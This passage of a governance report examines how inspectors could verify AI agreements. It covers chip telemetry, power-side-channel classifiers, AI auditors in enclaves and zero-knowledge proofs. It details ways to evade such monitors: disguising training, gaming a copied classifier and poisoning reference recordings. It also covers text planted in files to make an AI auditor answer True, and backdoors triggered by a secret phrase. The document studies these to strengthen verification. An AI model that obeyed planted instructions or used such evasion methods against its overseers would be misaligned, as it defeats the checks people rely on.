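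None of this shows that a chip is unaltered. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that their method does not prove that the firmware is intact, and a hidden function need not affect memory delays. If the host had rigged the chip before the first measurement, the chip would still match its own map, just as a fake warhead would match a template made from it. The host also runs the machine that reports the delays and might try to replay an old recording. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores measurements for cases where neither the GPU nor its host is trustworthy, but these measurements estimate how hard a chip is working and do not identify the chip.

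The method hardly needs an information barrier. The delays come from a test program and contain nothing about the host's models, so the inspector can read every number, as New START inspectors did with their neutron counts. Only the location might be sensitive, for instance at a military site.

### Limiting the links between servers

A correctly identified chip can still train a forbidden model. One remedy is to slow the links between groups of chips enough to make large-scale training impractical. Developers usually train many copies of a large model at once, and these copies have to combine their weight updates after every step, but copies that answer customers don't need to communicate with one another.

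*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* estimates the data rates needed to train and run DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights. Each training step would produce about 1.3 terabytes of adjustments to those weights, a rate of roughly 100 gigabytes a second. A group of 72 chips answering customers would need only about 1.4 megabytes a second.

Diana Sarbakysh and Art Moskvin, working under a supervisor from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tested the idea on two servers with two A100 chips each. They chose a limit of 1 megabyte a second.

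| Workload | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Answering in text | About 10 kilobytes a second |
| Generating images | Peaks of about 700 kilobytes a second |
| Training that exchanges data rarely | Bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes a second |
| Ordinary training | 2 to 3 gigabytes a second |

The third workload imitated a host trying to evade the limit. It used DiLoCo, a method in which the servers combined their adjustments only once every 500 steps. This cut total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the bursts still set off the alarm.

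A device that enforced the limit would have a less clear effect, because it would slow some runs much more than others. At 1 megabyte a second, the ordinary run's 10 terabytes would take about 116 days to transfer. DiLoCo's 100 gigabytes would take only about 28 hours, so the limit would have delayed that small run but not prevented it. For a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, a single exchange of 1.3 terabytes would take more than two weeks, so the limit would be much more effective against the largest models, unless the host found a way to compress the exchanges.

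The experiments included too few workloads to give an error rate. Loading a model onto the servers also exceeded the limit, so it is a likely source of false alarms. Misses are a bigger concern, because the researchers did not test whether the limit would prevent reinforcement learning. This kind of training is mostly inference, since the model generates many answers and learns from the results. Their monitor was also software running on the host's own machines, a setup they call "trivially spoofable".

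A physical limiter would not need an information barrier, because it does not have to report anything. The inspector would only have to check that it works and that no other cable bypasses it. A monitor that reports traffic volumes would reveal how busy the host's service is and a little about the models.

### Telling training from inference

To tell whether a chip is training a model or running inference, an inspector can look for the repeating pattern of training steps. Each step has a forward pass, which runs the model on some data; a backward pass, which calculates how to change the weights; and an update, which changes them. Inference has only the forward pass. Other clues are weaker. For example, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the numerical precision of the calculations does not reliably distinguish training from inference.

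*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, utilisation, memory, clock speed and temperature. The readings were recorded once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU. A classifier combines the results of 400 decision trees into a probability that the chip is training. The attribute is "training", and the threshold is the probability at which the classifier labels the chip as training.

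The classifier was right 98.2 per cent of the time. It missed 1.1 per cent of training workloads and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of other workloads. If an inspector checked 10,000 chips once and 100 of them were secretly training, the classifier would correctly flag about 99 and wrongly flag about 303, so about three in four alarms would be false.

Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds playing both host and inspector. As the host, they disguised training by slowing it down, mixing it with inference or making it resemble cryptocurrency mining. As the inspector, they retrained the classifier on the disguises they had seen and tested it on one they had held back. The classifier detected at least 99.6 per cent of disguised training spread over several GPUs.

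In the last round, the simulated host had a copy of the classifier. One tactic was to train only while the copy estimated the probability of training at below 30 per cent, and otherwise switch to other work. Such tactics evaded the existing classifier up to 94 per cent of the time. After retraining on related tactics, the classifier detected 87 per cent of disguised training of whole models, but only 43 per cent of disguised LoRA, a method that uses less compute by training a small add-on to a model.

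These results depend on the readings being genuine, but the readings pass through software the host controls. Manifund's *adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors* describes a follow-up project that uses separate sensors for this reason.

Jason Hausenloy and a colleague named Li gave similar readings to a language model instead. According to Cankaya, their inspector is a version of Claude that reads power, utilisation, memory, clock and temperature data, then returns a verdict, its confidence and the signals behind its decision. Cankaya does not report a threshold or error rates. The demonstration also classified models by size, so even these coarse readings contain more information than the answer an inspector needs. A barrier would have to release only the verdict, without the explanation.

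In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around a GPU's power cables, so their measurements did not rely on the host's software. From five-second recordings, their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy on AI models that were not in its training data. They then tested four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28 to 69 per cent. The classifier detected three of them at least 99 per cent of the time, even when its training data did not include that disguise.

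The fourth disguise, LoRA hidden among long stretches of inference, was detected less often, at rates from 48 to 88 per cent depending on the AI model. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added a rule based on the brief dip in current when the chip updates the weights. The dip is measured as a fraction of the usual current, so a drop from 100 units to 32 is a dip of 0.68, about the median for this disguise. The rule required a dip of at least 0.32 with mostly low-frequency content, and raised detection to at least 98 per cent.

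A classifier can fail on work that differs from the examples it learned from. Kimpson, a researcher at the University of Melbourne, ran two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier on new recordings. One version always labelled the reading of customers' prompts, an ordinary part of inference, as training. The other almost never made that mistake but completely missed a training run that shared the chip with inference.

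### From a current reading to a verdict

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested an alternative that resembles a warhead template. The inspector records the chip's supply current while it does only the work the host has declared, then looks for anything that differs from that recording. This requires no examples of training workloads in advance.

The probe takes about 200,000 readings a second, so a five-second window contains about a million. Software reduces each window to 25 numbers that describe the signal's pattern, such as how regularly the current rises and falls. A program called an isolation forest then divides the reference recordings with random cuts. An unusual window takes few cuts to separate from the rest, so it gets a high score.

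Kimpson's threshold was 0.629. A new window begins every second, and the alarm sounds if the scores for three of five consecutive windows exceed it. If the host has declared only inference, no alarm means "inference" and an alarm means "possible training". The table applies this rule to two sets of invented scores, one for honest inference and one for a short burst of hidden training.

| Threshold | Honest inference: 0.45, 0.57, 0.52, 0.58, 0.56 | Hidden training: 0.58, 0.66, 0.69, 0.67, 0.61 |
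|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 3 windows flagged, false alarm | 5 windows flagged, correct alarm |
| 0.629 | None flagged, correct | 3 windows flagged, correct alarm |
| 0.68 | None flagged, correct | 1 window flagged, training missed |

In the test, the monitor detected all 188 scored episodes in which training alternated with inference, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, most of which was idle time. If every chip behaved like this one, a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Raising the threshold would reduce that number, but even a small increase could make the monitor miss hidden training, which scored as low as 0.66. Declared work scored as high as 0.68.

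An alarm also does not prove that the chip was training. Undeclared work unrelated to AI scored just as high, so the inspector would have to investigate.

The host's best opportunity to cheat is when the inspector records the reference. Kimpson set the threshold using 340 windows of declared work, at a level that about 5 per cent of them would exceed. Adding 18 windows (90 seconds) of training raised the threshold enough to hide one training run completely, with no sign from the monitor that anything was wrong.

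An honest mistake can have the same effect. In another test, the reference recordings omitted idle time, but the recordings used to set the threshold included it. The threshold rose to 0.786, and the monitor raised no false alarms but missed all 188 episodes.

Inspectors could test the monitor by having the chip do some known training, much as warhead inspectors would measure a reference source. Testing it on an obvious example is not enough, because with the 18 extra windows the monitor still caught more than 99 per cent of undisguised training while missing the hidden run. The Sarov demonstration also left harder cases untested, since it used only clear ones.

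Kimpson's experiment used one GPU and a very small model, with 168 million weights. A host that serves many models would have to let the inspector record every kind of work it does.

### Measuring a whole building

A probe on every chip would be expensive, so an inspector might prefer a meter on the building's power supply. But an inspector can learn little from the total power draw alone. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts and argues that a load of this size does not identify a building as an AI site.

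Changes in the load are more informative. During a large training run, the chips alternate between calculating, which takes a lot of power, and exchanging results, which takes less. The cycle lasts about a second. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a meter that takes at least two readings a second and software that follows this rhythm as it drifts. The software detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1 per cent of five-minute observations.

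Drastically varying the amount of work in each cycle was the only one of eight disguises tested that worked well against the software. It hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but over a full day the software caught at least 87 per cent of these disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. In small experiments, the disguise also made the host use roughly two to four times as much computing to train an equally good model. However, the power data were simulated, and other machinery with a similar rhythm could set off the alarm.

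A meter is much worse at showing how much computation took place. The energy used per operation depends on the numbers involved, their format and the chip's voltage, all of which the host controls. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), by the same three researchers, uses measurements of A100 chips to calculate how much work a host could hide. In the worst case, the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the machine's capacity, measured in the number format the host had declared. The figure can exceed 100 because the hidden work might use a faster format. With the tightest restrictions, including rerunning the declared work, it fell to 5.9 per cent.

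### What the readings would reveal

The case for an information barrier is strongest for a fast probe on a chip's power cable. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that used physical signals to recover the structure and weights of AI models, and others that reconstructed users' text. An inspector with the probe's full recordings might do the same, although no one has shown this with the recordings used here.

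Slower sampling would remove some of the detail. With 256 times fewer readings, the accuracy of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier fell only from 96.6 to 94.6 per cent. That is a better trade-off than designers of warhead barriers expected when they advised against blurring measurements. But slow readings can still reveal things a competitor would like to know, because the rhythm of a training run depends on the model's size and how the developer divides the work among chips.

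A barrier for these measurements could be fairly simple. Calculating 25 numbers and a score every second takes far less computing power than rerunning a large AI model, so the inspector would not have to trust an advanced chip. As at Los Alamos, the light should change rarely, perhaps once a day. If it could change every second, it would carry up to 86,400 bits a day and might show when the host switched jobs.

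Certification is harder to arrange. The host would want to examine the software, including the classifier and the threshold, before allowing the device near its power cables. Designers of warhead barriers could accept this because knowing the test does not change the plutonium in the container. But a host that knows how a classifier works can adjust its training to evade it, as Rahman and Tajdari found. Inspectors could respond by analysing stored recordings later with new software, as Cankaya proposes for network traffic.

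## AI auditors and cryptographic proofs that return only a verdict

With current probes, an inspector can find signs that a chip is training a model but cannot tell whether the training code follows an agreed safety rule. Someone has to read the code to check that, and no fixed threshold can determine the answer. One proposal is to have an AI model read the host's files and reply in a single agreed word. Another is to use zero-knowledge proofs, which let an inspector check a calculation without seeing the secret numbers in it. A proof can establish which model produced an answer, but an AI model is better suited to checking whether code does what the document describes, because nobody can write that test as an equation.

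### An auditor with four possible answers

Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, describes a protocol built around an AI auditor, a program that uses a large language model and runs inside a secure enclave. An audit has five steps:

1. The host hashes every file and signs a hash of the whole list, which commits it to the files before the inspector asks anything.
2. The enclave attests which auditor program it has loaded, and both sides compare this with the published code.
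3. The inspector sends a question. The auditor can list, read and search the host's files, making up to 50 requests per question in Rowstron's example.
4. A simple filter lets out only True, False, Unsure or Error.
5. The host and the auditor both sign a running hash of everything the auditor read, together with the verdict.

The inspector never sees the auditor's reasons. A full explanation exists, but only the host has the key to decrypt it.

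The inspector also uses an AI model, which breaks a broad question into small ones and chooses each after seeing the previous answer. The host limits the number of questions, for instance to 40. Each answer is one of four options, so it carries at most two bits, and 40 answers reveal at most 80 bits.

### Tests on 21 codebases

Rowstron tried the system on the published code of 21 computer science papers, treating the code as secret. Two questions were whether the code implemented what the paper described and whether there was good evidence that it had produced the paper's results. Three more were about the code alone, including whether it seemed complete and tested.

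With the right paper, the system answered yes to 37 of the 42 comparison questions, and Rowstron judged the five exceptions fair. With a wrong paper chosen at random, it answered no to all 42. It also found a real discrepancy in Rowstron's project, where a draft of the paper described limits on questions, but the code did not yet contain those limits.

A random wrong paper is an easy fake to spot, however. A cheating host would submit code that follows the rule almost everywhere.

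The answers about the code alone are less reassuring, because 18 of the 63 changed between the two runs even though they should not depend on which paper the inspector holds. Rowstron thinks these were mostly borderline cases. Rowstron also gave the code, the papers and the verdicts to Gemini CLI, a Google coding tool, which disagreed with 11 of the 105 answers from the first run. In one case, the auditor had called a codebase complete when its source files were empty skeletons. The tool and the auditor both relied on Google's Gemini models, so this check could easily have missed mistakes they shared.

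With the right paper, each audit took 20 to 85 minutes and used 23 to 54 small questions. Seven of the 21 audits would have run out of questions if a limit of 40 had applied to the whole audit.

The tests did not show whether the system keeps secrets. Rowstron's computer had no suitable enclave, so the software imitated one, and the auditor sent material from the files to a Gemini model over the internet. A smaller model could run entirely inside the enclave, but it would be a weaker auditor. The trial of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite suggests that commercial models can now run in enclaves too, though a host that owns the building may be able to break into the enclaves.

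### Text planted in the files

The host can try to manipulate the auditor by planting text in the files, such as a code comment telling it to ignore errors and answer True. Rowstron concedes that the protocol cannot keep such text out without making the audit worse, because the auditor has to read the files to judge them.

The protocol instead relies on tampering leaving evidence. The host has committed to its files, so it cannot plant text in response to a question, or remove that text afterwards, without changing the hashes. If the host hides a file from the search results and the auditor later opens that file, the auditor can notice the omission and stop with an Error.

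This evidence deters a host only if somebody can examine it, but the host holds the cryptographic key to the explanation and keeps its log private. Rowstron expects courts or contracts to deal with suspected cheating, but no court can easily force a rival state to hand over a key. The inspector could ask the auditor whether the files contain planted instructions, but the auditor is itself an AI model, and those instructions may have manipulated it.

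Because the auditor's code is public, a host with access to the same model could also practise on a private copy, editing the planted text until the copy reliably answered True. The 21 codebases don't show how often this would work, because they came from researchers who had no reason to deceive an AI auditor.

### Authenticating a judgement

A plutonium threshold is relatively easy to authenticate. An engineer can read the few instructions that compare the mass with 2 kilograms, and the parties can test them with sources above and below the limit. If a 3-kilogram source passes, a 4-kilogram one should too.

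An AI model's verdict depends on billions of weights that nobody can read as instructions. A hash can show that the enclave loaded the agreed weights, but not how the model will judge a file it has never seen. Success on one codebase is weak evidence of success on the next. Whoever trained the model could also have taught it to approve any file containing a secret phrase, and no inspection of the circuits could find this backdoor. Cankaya lists detecting such backdoors as an open problem. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, an AI evaluator that both sides trusted could check complex properties without disclosing secrets, but only if the technology develops favourably.

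*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) models auditors built on the same AI model and finds that the chance of missing a fault levels off as more are added. Suppose an auditor misses 20 per cent of deceptions and half of those misses come from a weakness in the underlying model. A thousand copies would still miss 10 per cent. Two auditors whose mistakes were fully independent would miss only 4 per cent, though the paper treats full independence as an ideal that real pairs do not reach.

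Using different models would also make it harder to get a verdict, because Cankaya's auditing environment releases one only if the clusters agree. Different models would often disagree about borderline cases, since many of Rowstron's answers changed even when only one model was used.

The audit protocol in *Who Audits Whom* requires a named human to sign the final opinion. In an inspection that must protect secrets, that person would have to either see the evidence, and so learn the secrets, or sign based only on one-word answers.

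A reader of Cankaya's draft objected that an AI auditor's false alarms would give a cheating host the same excuse that malfunctions do in recomputation. Cankaya mentions Anthropic's Clio as a commercial precedent for caution. Clio analyses how customers use Claude and gives staff only general summaries, and Anthropic deliberately does not connect it to automatic enforcement.

### What a zero-knowledge proof proves

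Zero-knowledge proofs avoid the need for judgement by proving an exact statement. Cankaya gives its general form:

"I know a secret w for which C(x, w) = y."

For a chatbot, x is the customer's question, y is the answer, w contains the model weights and every intermediate number, and C is the sequence of calculations that turns x into y. The host publishes a commitment to the weights beforehand, so the proof also ties the answer to that particular model. If the question and answer are secret too, the host can move them into w and publish only their hashes.

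C is normally public. It includes the model's architecture, such as the number of layers, because the proof system builds its equations from that architecture. A company would therefore have to disclose its architecture even if it considers it a trade secret. Cankaya cites one method, by Guo, Qu, Guo and Zhang, that hides everything about the architecture except its approximate size, but the method works on a type of network used mainly for images.

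To see how a short check can cover a long calculation, suppose that the host writes three steps as equations. Let e₁, e₂ and e₃ be the errors in them, each of which is zero if the equation holds. The host commits to all its numbers, and only then does the inspector choose a random number r and check that:

e₁ + e₂r + e₃r² = 0

If all three equations hold, the sum is zero whatever r is. If any of them fails, at most two values of r make the sum zero. With r chosen from billions of values, a false calculation has almost no chance of passing. The host cannot adjust its errors to suit r because it has already committed to them. Real systems combine billions of equations in a similar way and choose r from a much larger range. They also let the inspector run the check without receiving all the numbers. Random masking hides the few values the proof does disclose, much as the preloaded bubbles hide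 a warhead's image.

A proof without masking can be convincing and still leak secret information. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) describes a fast proof system without masking and estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a secret model's weights.

These systems calculate with whole numbers, while AI chips use rounded decimals, so the host must convert its model to a whole-number version, which behaves slightly differently. In Sable's version of one model, the most likely next token matched the original's 86.3 per cent of the time. The proof applies only to the converted model, so a company would have to serve that version to its customers. Cankaya's program can reproduce a chip's exact rounding, but nobody has yet run such a program inside a proof.

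### From 803 seconds to about nine

In 2024, a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on one A100 chip to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. A model can check all the tokens of a finished answer in one such pass, and *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) notes that recent systems prove a whole generated sequence at once. *DiFR* (2025) repeats an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer would take 18 days at zkLLM's speed, but that estimate assumes a separate proof for every token.

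The most capable zero-knowledge system with published timings is FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026 with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that it handles about 110 tokens a second on one H100. That averages about nine seconds per 1,024-token request, although Solberg notes that FlashProve works in batches of 24.

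| | zkLLM | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2024 | 2026 | 2026 |
| Model size | 13 billion parameters | 400 billion, about 17 billion used per token | 32 billion |
| Tokens covered | 2,048 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
| Time on one chip | 803 seconds | About 9 seconds | 92.5 seconds |
| Hides the weights | Yes | Yes | No |

The three systems ran on different chips, so hardware accounts for some of the improvement. They also check different things. Solberg points out that FlashProve's default proof checks only one token, the model's most likely next token. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but against a looser standard and without checking the random sampling that chatbots commonly use to vary their answers. Sable checks the whole reply, including the sampling and the point where the model stopped. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes zero-knowledge proofs that also cover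 a full reply.

Pogorelec reports that proving with FlashProve still takes about 72 times as much chip time as ordinary use of the same model, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested. Checking a proof takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor with 24 threads.

The inspector can check the proof at home without trusting any of the host's chips, which is a great advantage over an enclave or a sealed auditing environment. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development. Cankaya treats them as a "plan B" that would replace the auditing environment if they mature, because the inspector's devices would then not need to handle the host's data. The network taps would still have to supply the hashes that tie each proof to real traffic.

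The host worries about leaks, and it cannot limit them by keeping the output small, because a FlashProve proof is 18.78 megabytes, or about 150 million bits. It has to rely on the mathematics and the program instead. The developers proved the protocol's secrecy in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, but Pogorelec reports that they do not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match.

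Checks that need less computation give up some of this protection. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that commits to a whole calculation in 5.8 milliseconds and then opens a few randomly chosen parts. The method relies on weaker assumptions than standard cryptography, and each check reveals some of the model's weights. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) instead describes a way to prove a random sample of a model's layers, and its tests include a single run of a 70-billion-parameter model.

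A host could prove that it carried out each training step correctly on the data it had committed to. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* describes ways to combine those proofs into one certificate for a whole run, and *zkLLMPoT* (2026) is a recent attempt at proofs of training for large language models. Another kind of proof takes less computation, but shows only that the finished model reaches a stated score on inputs that an auditor chooses. The amount of computation needed for this proof does not depend on the length of the training run, so it could not be used to enforce a limit on how much computing the run used.

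### Proving a small sample

Inspectors can ask for proofs of only a sample of answers. Cankaya used the sampling formula from the network tap proposal to calculate what zkLLM, at its 2024 speed, could achieve for a fleet of 200,000 chips that handles 17 billion requests a day. At 803 seconds per proof, one chip can produce about 108 proofs a day. The last column of the table shows the share of rule-breaking requests that inspectors could rule out with 95 per cent confidence after a day without failures.

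| Chips making proofs | Share of fleet | Proofs a day | Violations ruled out above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005% | About 110 | 2.7% |
| 10 | 0.005% | About 1,100 | 0.28% |
| 100 | 0.05% | About 11,000 | 0.028% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | About 108,000 | 0.0028% |

Even this old system could therefore provide useful evidence using a tiny part of the fleet. For a model 100 times larger, Cankaya expects each proof to take ten times as much computation, so 1,000 chips would be needed to do what 100 do for the smaller model.

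At FlashProve's speed, a single H100 could make about 9,300 proofs a day, enough to rule out a violation rate above about 0.03 per cent. With the default setting, though, that limit would apply to the share of false tokens rather than false answers. The system also cannot yet handle requests longer than 1,024 tokens.

In a fleet of this size, a limit of 0.028 per cent still allows almost five million bad requests a day. The proofs would show only that the declared model produced the answers, so the inspector would still need a way to judge their content.

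In principle, a host could run an AI auditor on its own computers and prove that the verdict came from running the auditor correctly, which would remove the need for an enclave. But Rowstron's auditor made between 204 and 1,228 requests for files and searches in each audit, and current proofs can't cover that much text. The proof also wouldn't protect against text planted to mislead the auditor, because the auditor's calculations would still be correct even if its verdict were wrong.

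### How much a series of verdicts reveals

An answer that can take one of k values reveals at most log₂(k) bits. The limit is one bit for a yes-or-no answer and two bits for an answer chosen from Rowstron's four options. For n answers, the limit is n × log₂(k) bits.

An inspector can get close to this limit by choosing each question based on the last answer. Suppose a warhead component measures between 0 and 1,023 millimetres. The inspector asks whether it is at least 512 millimetres, then halves the remaining range with each new question. Ten answers give the dimension to the nearest millimetre, although none would reveal much alone.

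| Secret | Size | Yes-or-no answers needed | Sessions of 40 four-way answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a company uses a certain training method | 1 bit | 1 | 1 |
| The dimension above | 10 bits | 10 | 1 |
| A training setting stored in two bytes | 16 bits | 16 | 1 |
| An encryption key | 256 bits | 256 | 4 |
| A page of code | 2,000 bytes | 16,000 | 200 |
| Model weights | 1 terabyte | 8 trillion | 100 billion |

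These numbers are minimums, calculated on the assumption that the auditor answers every question correctly. One-word verdicts protect model weights well, since stealing a terabyte at one session an hour would take more than 11 million years. But a training secret can take up as few bits as a weapon dimension, and a competitor might value a single "yes" about a new method more than gigabytes of ordinary code.

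Rowstron argues that a limit of 80 bits per session protects a 256-bit key. This is true of one session, but four sessions could reveal the full key. The auditor erases its memory after each session, so the host would have to keep a running total of the bits released and limit that total over the life of the agreement.

The time taken to answer can reveal more than the verdict does. When Rowstron's system audited its own code, the answers to six simple questions took between 16 and 126 seconds. If an inspector could distinguish 16 different delays, the timing of each answer could reveal up to four bits, twice as much as the verdict. Rowstron suggests making every answer take the same time, such as 20 minutes, but did not implement this. At that rate, forty questions would take more than 13 hours.

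Predictable answers reveal much less than the limit of one bit each. If an honest host passes 99.9 per cent of Cankaya's routine checks, each result carries only about 0.011 bits on average, so 3,000 checks a day reveal about 34 bits instead of 3,000. Similarly, repeating a test on a warhead barrier with a fixed threshold normally reveals nothing new. But repeated tests can reveal more about an item close to the threshold. If random noise makes the item pass 84 times out of 100, the inspector can work out that its true value is above the threshold by about one standard deviation of the noise.

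It is therefore safest for the host if both sides agree on every question in advance and consider what the answers would reveal in combination, as Britain and Norway advised for requests during an inspection. Rowstron suggests a weaker version, in which the host approves each question before the auditor answers it. Fixing the whole list would stop the inspector from narrowing down a secret step by step, but it would also rule out following up on a suspicious answer, and the ability to follow up is much of the reason for using an AI auditor instead of a fixed test.

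## Whether AI has an attribute worth measuring

Fixing every question in advance helps only if the parties know which answers indicate danger. They knew this for plutonium, because a plutonium bomb needs enough material of a suitable grade, the radiation comes from the plutonium itself, and neither fact will change. But a forbidden AI computation can run on the same chips as a permitted one. If it trains a model, it produces a file of numbers, and nobody can tell from that file alone how much computing went into it or how its owner intends to use it.

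Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, describe a shift from asking whether a substance is present to asking whether a capability is dangerous. They contrast AI chips with sarin, a nerve agent with no civilian use. Plutonium is a closer comparison, because it can also fuel power stations. The Trilateral Initiative's isotopic ratio could still separate weapons-grade plutonium from most civilian plutonium. An AI agreement would need a property that similarly separates dangerous AI from most civilian AI.

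### Total training computation

One candidate attribute, already used in law, is the amount of computation used to train a model. SB 53, California's 2025 law on AI safety, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to the National Law Review. An H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second in a common number format. At 40 per cent of that speed, 25,000 of them would reach the threshold in about 116 days.

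Much of the threshold's appeal is that a project of that size is hard to hide. More computing has also tended to produce more capable models, but developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. Kaplan also reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations, the threshold California set in 2025.

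If efficiency improves by a factor g each year, the computing needed for a given capability after t years is:

operations needed = original operations / g^t

The table assumes that efficiency triples every year.

| Years after the agreement | Operations for the same capability | H100s needed to finish in 116 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 25,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 8,300 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2,800 |
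| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 930 |

At that rate, parties would have to revise the threshold about every seven and a half months to keep it within a factor of two of its original meaning. The text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) includes a finding that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. Yet an analysis for the California State Assembly shows that, to satisfy opponents, the bill's sponsors removed the attorney general's power to adjust a definition by regulation. Rival states would probably find a treaty even harder to amend.

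A host could also stay within the numerical limit while defeating its purpose. It could divide a project among several companies or countries, train a small model on the answers of a larger one, or use the computing after training. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that letting a model reason for longer can add capabilities without a new training run.

Users of the forum LessWrong argued about whether computation limits can still work given Kaplan's figures. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called the figures really bad news for agreements that rely on verifying computing, because some plans assume that only large, monitored clusters can use the latest algorithms. Vladimir Nesov replied that the effect on such agreements depends on how much computing the dangerous capabilities need. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's largest models, took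 about 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and that later improvements have cut the computing needed by a factor of three. Matching the model would then still take about 10^26 operations.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that small clusters may also lag behind because many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In Davidson's invented example, a new design makes a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 four times as efficient. This only slightly weakens the case against thresholds, because a host could get the fourfold gain at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

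### Measuring the model or the research effort

A limit on how good the model is, rather than on what went into it, would not lose its meaning as algorithms improved. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes that developers compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. If pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, then over n tokens:

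log-perplexity = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would score ln 2, or about 0.69. Lower scores are better. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities to appear between about 0.68 and 0.70. He suggests "common limits" that developers would not cross until they had better ways to monitor AI behaviour.

This candidate is the most like plutonium mass, because a fixed formula turns secret inputs into one number, which an information barrier could compare with a threshold. But the two quantities change very differently over time. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined 13 OpenAI models for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Developers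 would have taken 11 months to cross Pachocki's window at the old rate, but would take less than seven weeks at the new one.

The score also depends on how a company divides text into tokens. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, objects that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers Anthropic's score. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total negative log probability of 1,040. If one company divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,600, the scores are 0.80 and 0.65, and only the second model appears to have crossed the limit. Measuring per character instead of per token would fix this.

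Reinforcement learning is a bigger loophole. Kaplan notes that the measure covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, and not the reinforcement learning that follows, in which a model learns to do things like write code and solve science problems. A host could stop pretraining just short of the limit and put its remaining effort into reinforcement learning.

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) makes the more general criticism that all scales of AI capability lack the equal steps of the Celsius scale. This matters a great deal for claims about how fast AI is improving, but less for a capability limit, because a pass or fail needs only a reliable ranking of models. Unequal steps do make it harder to say how dangerous models just below the limit are.

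Other proposals target the research instead of the model. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would have auditors check what share of a company's computing goes to making models more capable, and then cap that share. Their example company spends 64 per cent on such research, and they estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a period of runaway AI progress) by a year. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, also favours restricting research computing, and uses a model in which the pace of software progress is proportional to:

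(research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

By this formula, cutting the share from 64 to 15 per cent would reduce the pace to about 52 per cent of its previous level. But the company could restore the pace by slightly more than tripling its research labour, and AI systems can now supply much of that labour. A company could also relabel research as customer service. Larsen and Dean anticipate one version of this by counting how much of the customer traffic the company later trains on. To check the labels, the inspector would have to learn what each job was for, which is much harder than measuring how busy the chips are.

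### Which activity and which model

A ban on training would at least be easy to state. If inspectors found only inference on a cluster, they could conclude that nobody was using it to change a model's weights. That finding would be useful during an agreed pause, but it would not show how dangerous existing models are. The host could still improve those models' results by giving them more time to reason. It could also use the inspected cluster to generate practice answers for reinforcement learning, since this work would look like inference, and update the weights elsewhere. The definition of training would need revision whenever developers changed how models learn. If models began to update their weights while serving customers, training and inference would no longer be separate activities.

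An approved list is much more precise, because a matching hash identifies a file almost beyond doubt. But a match shows only that somebody approved the file. Whoever compiles the list must still judge which files are dangerous, and needs another attribute to do so.

Approving a file also does not determine how the host uses it. An approved model could become more dangerous if the host gave it new tools or different instructions, or had a thousand copies work together, even though its weights stayed the same. But even a harmless correction to the weights would produce a new hash, so the parties would have to update the list with every release.

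### Passing a safety test

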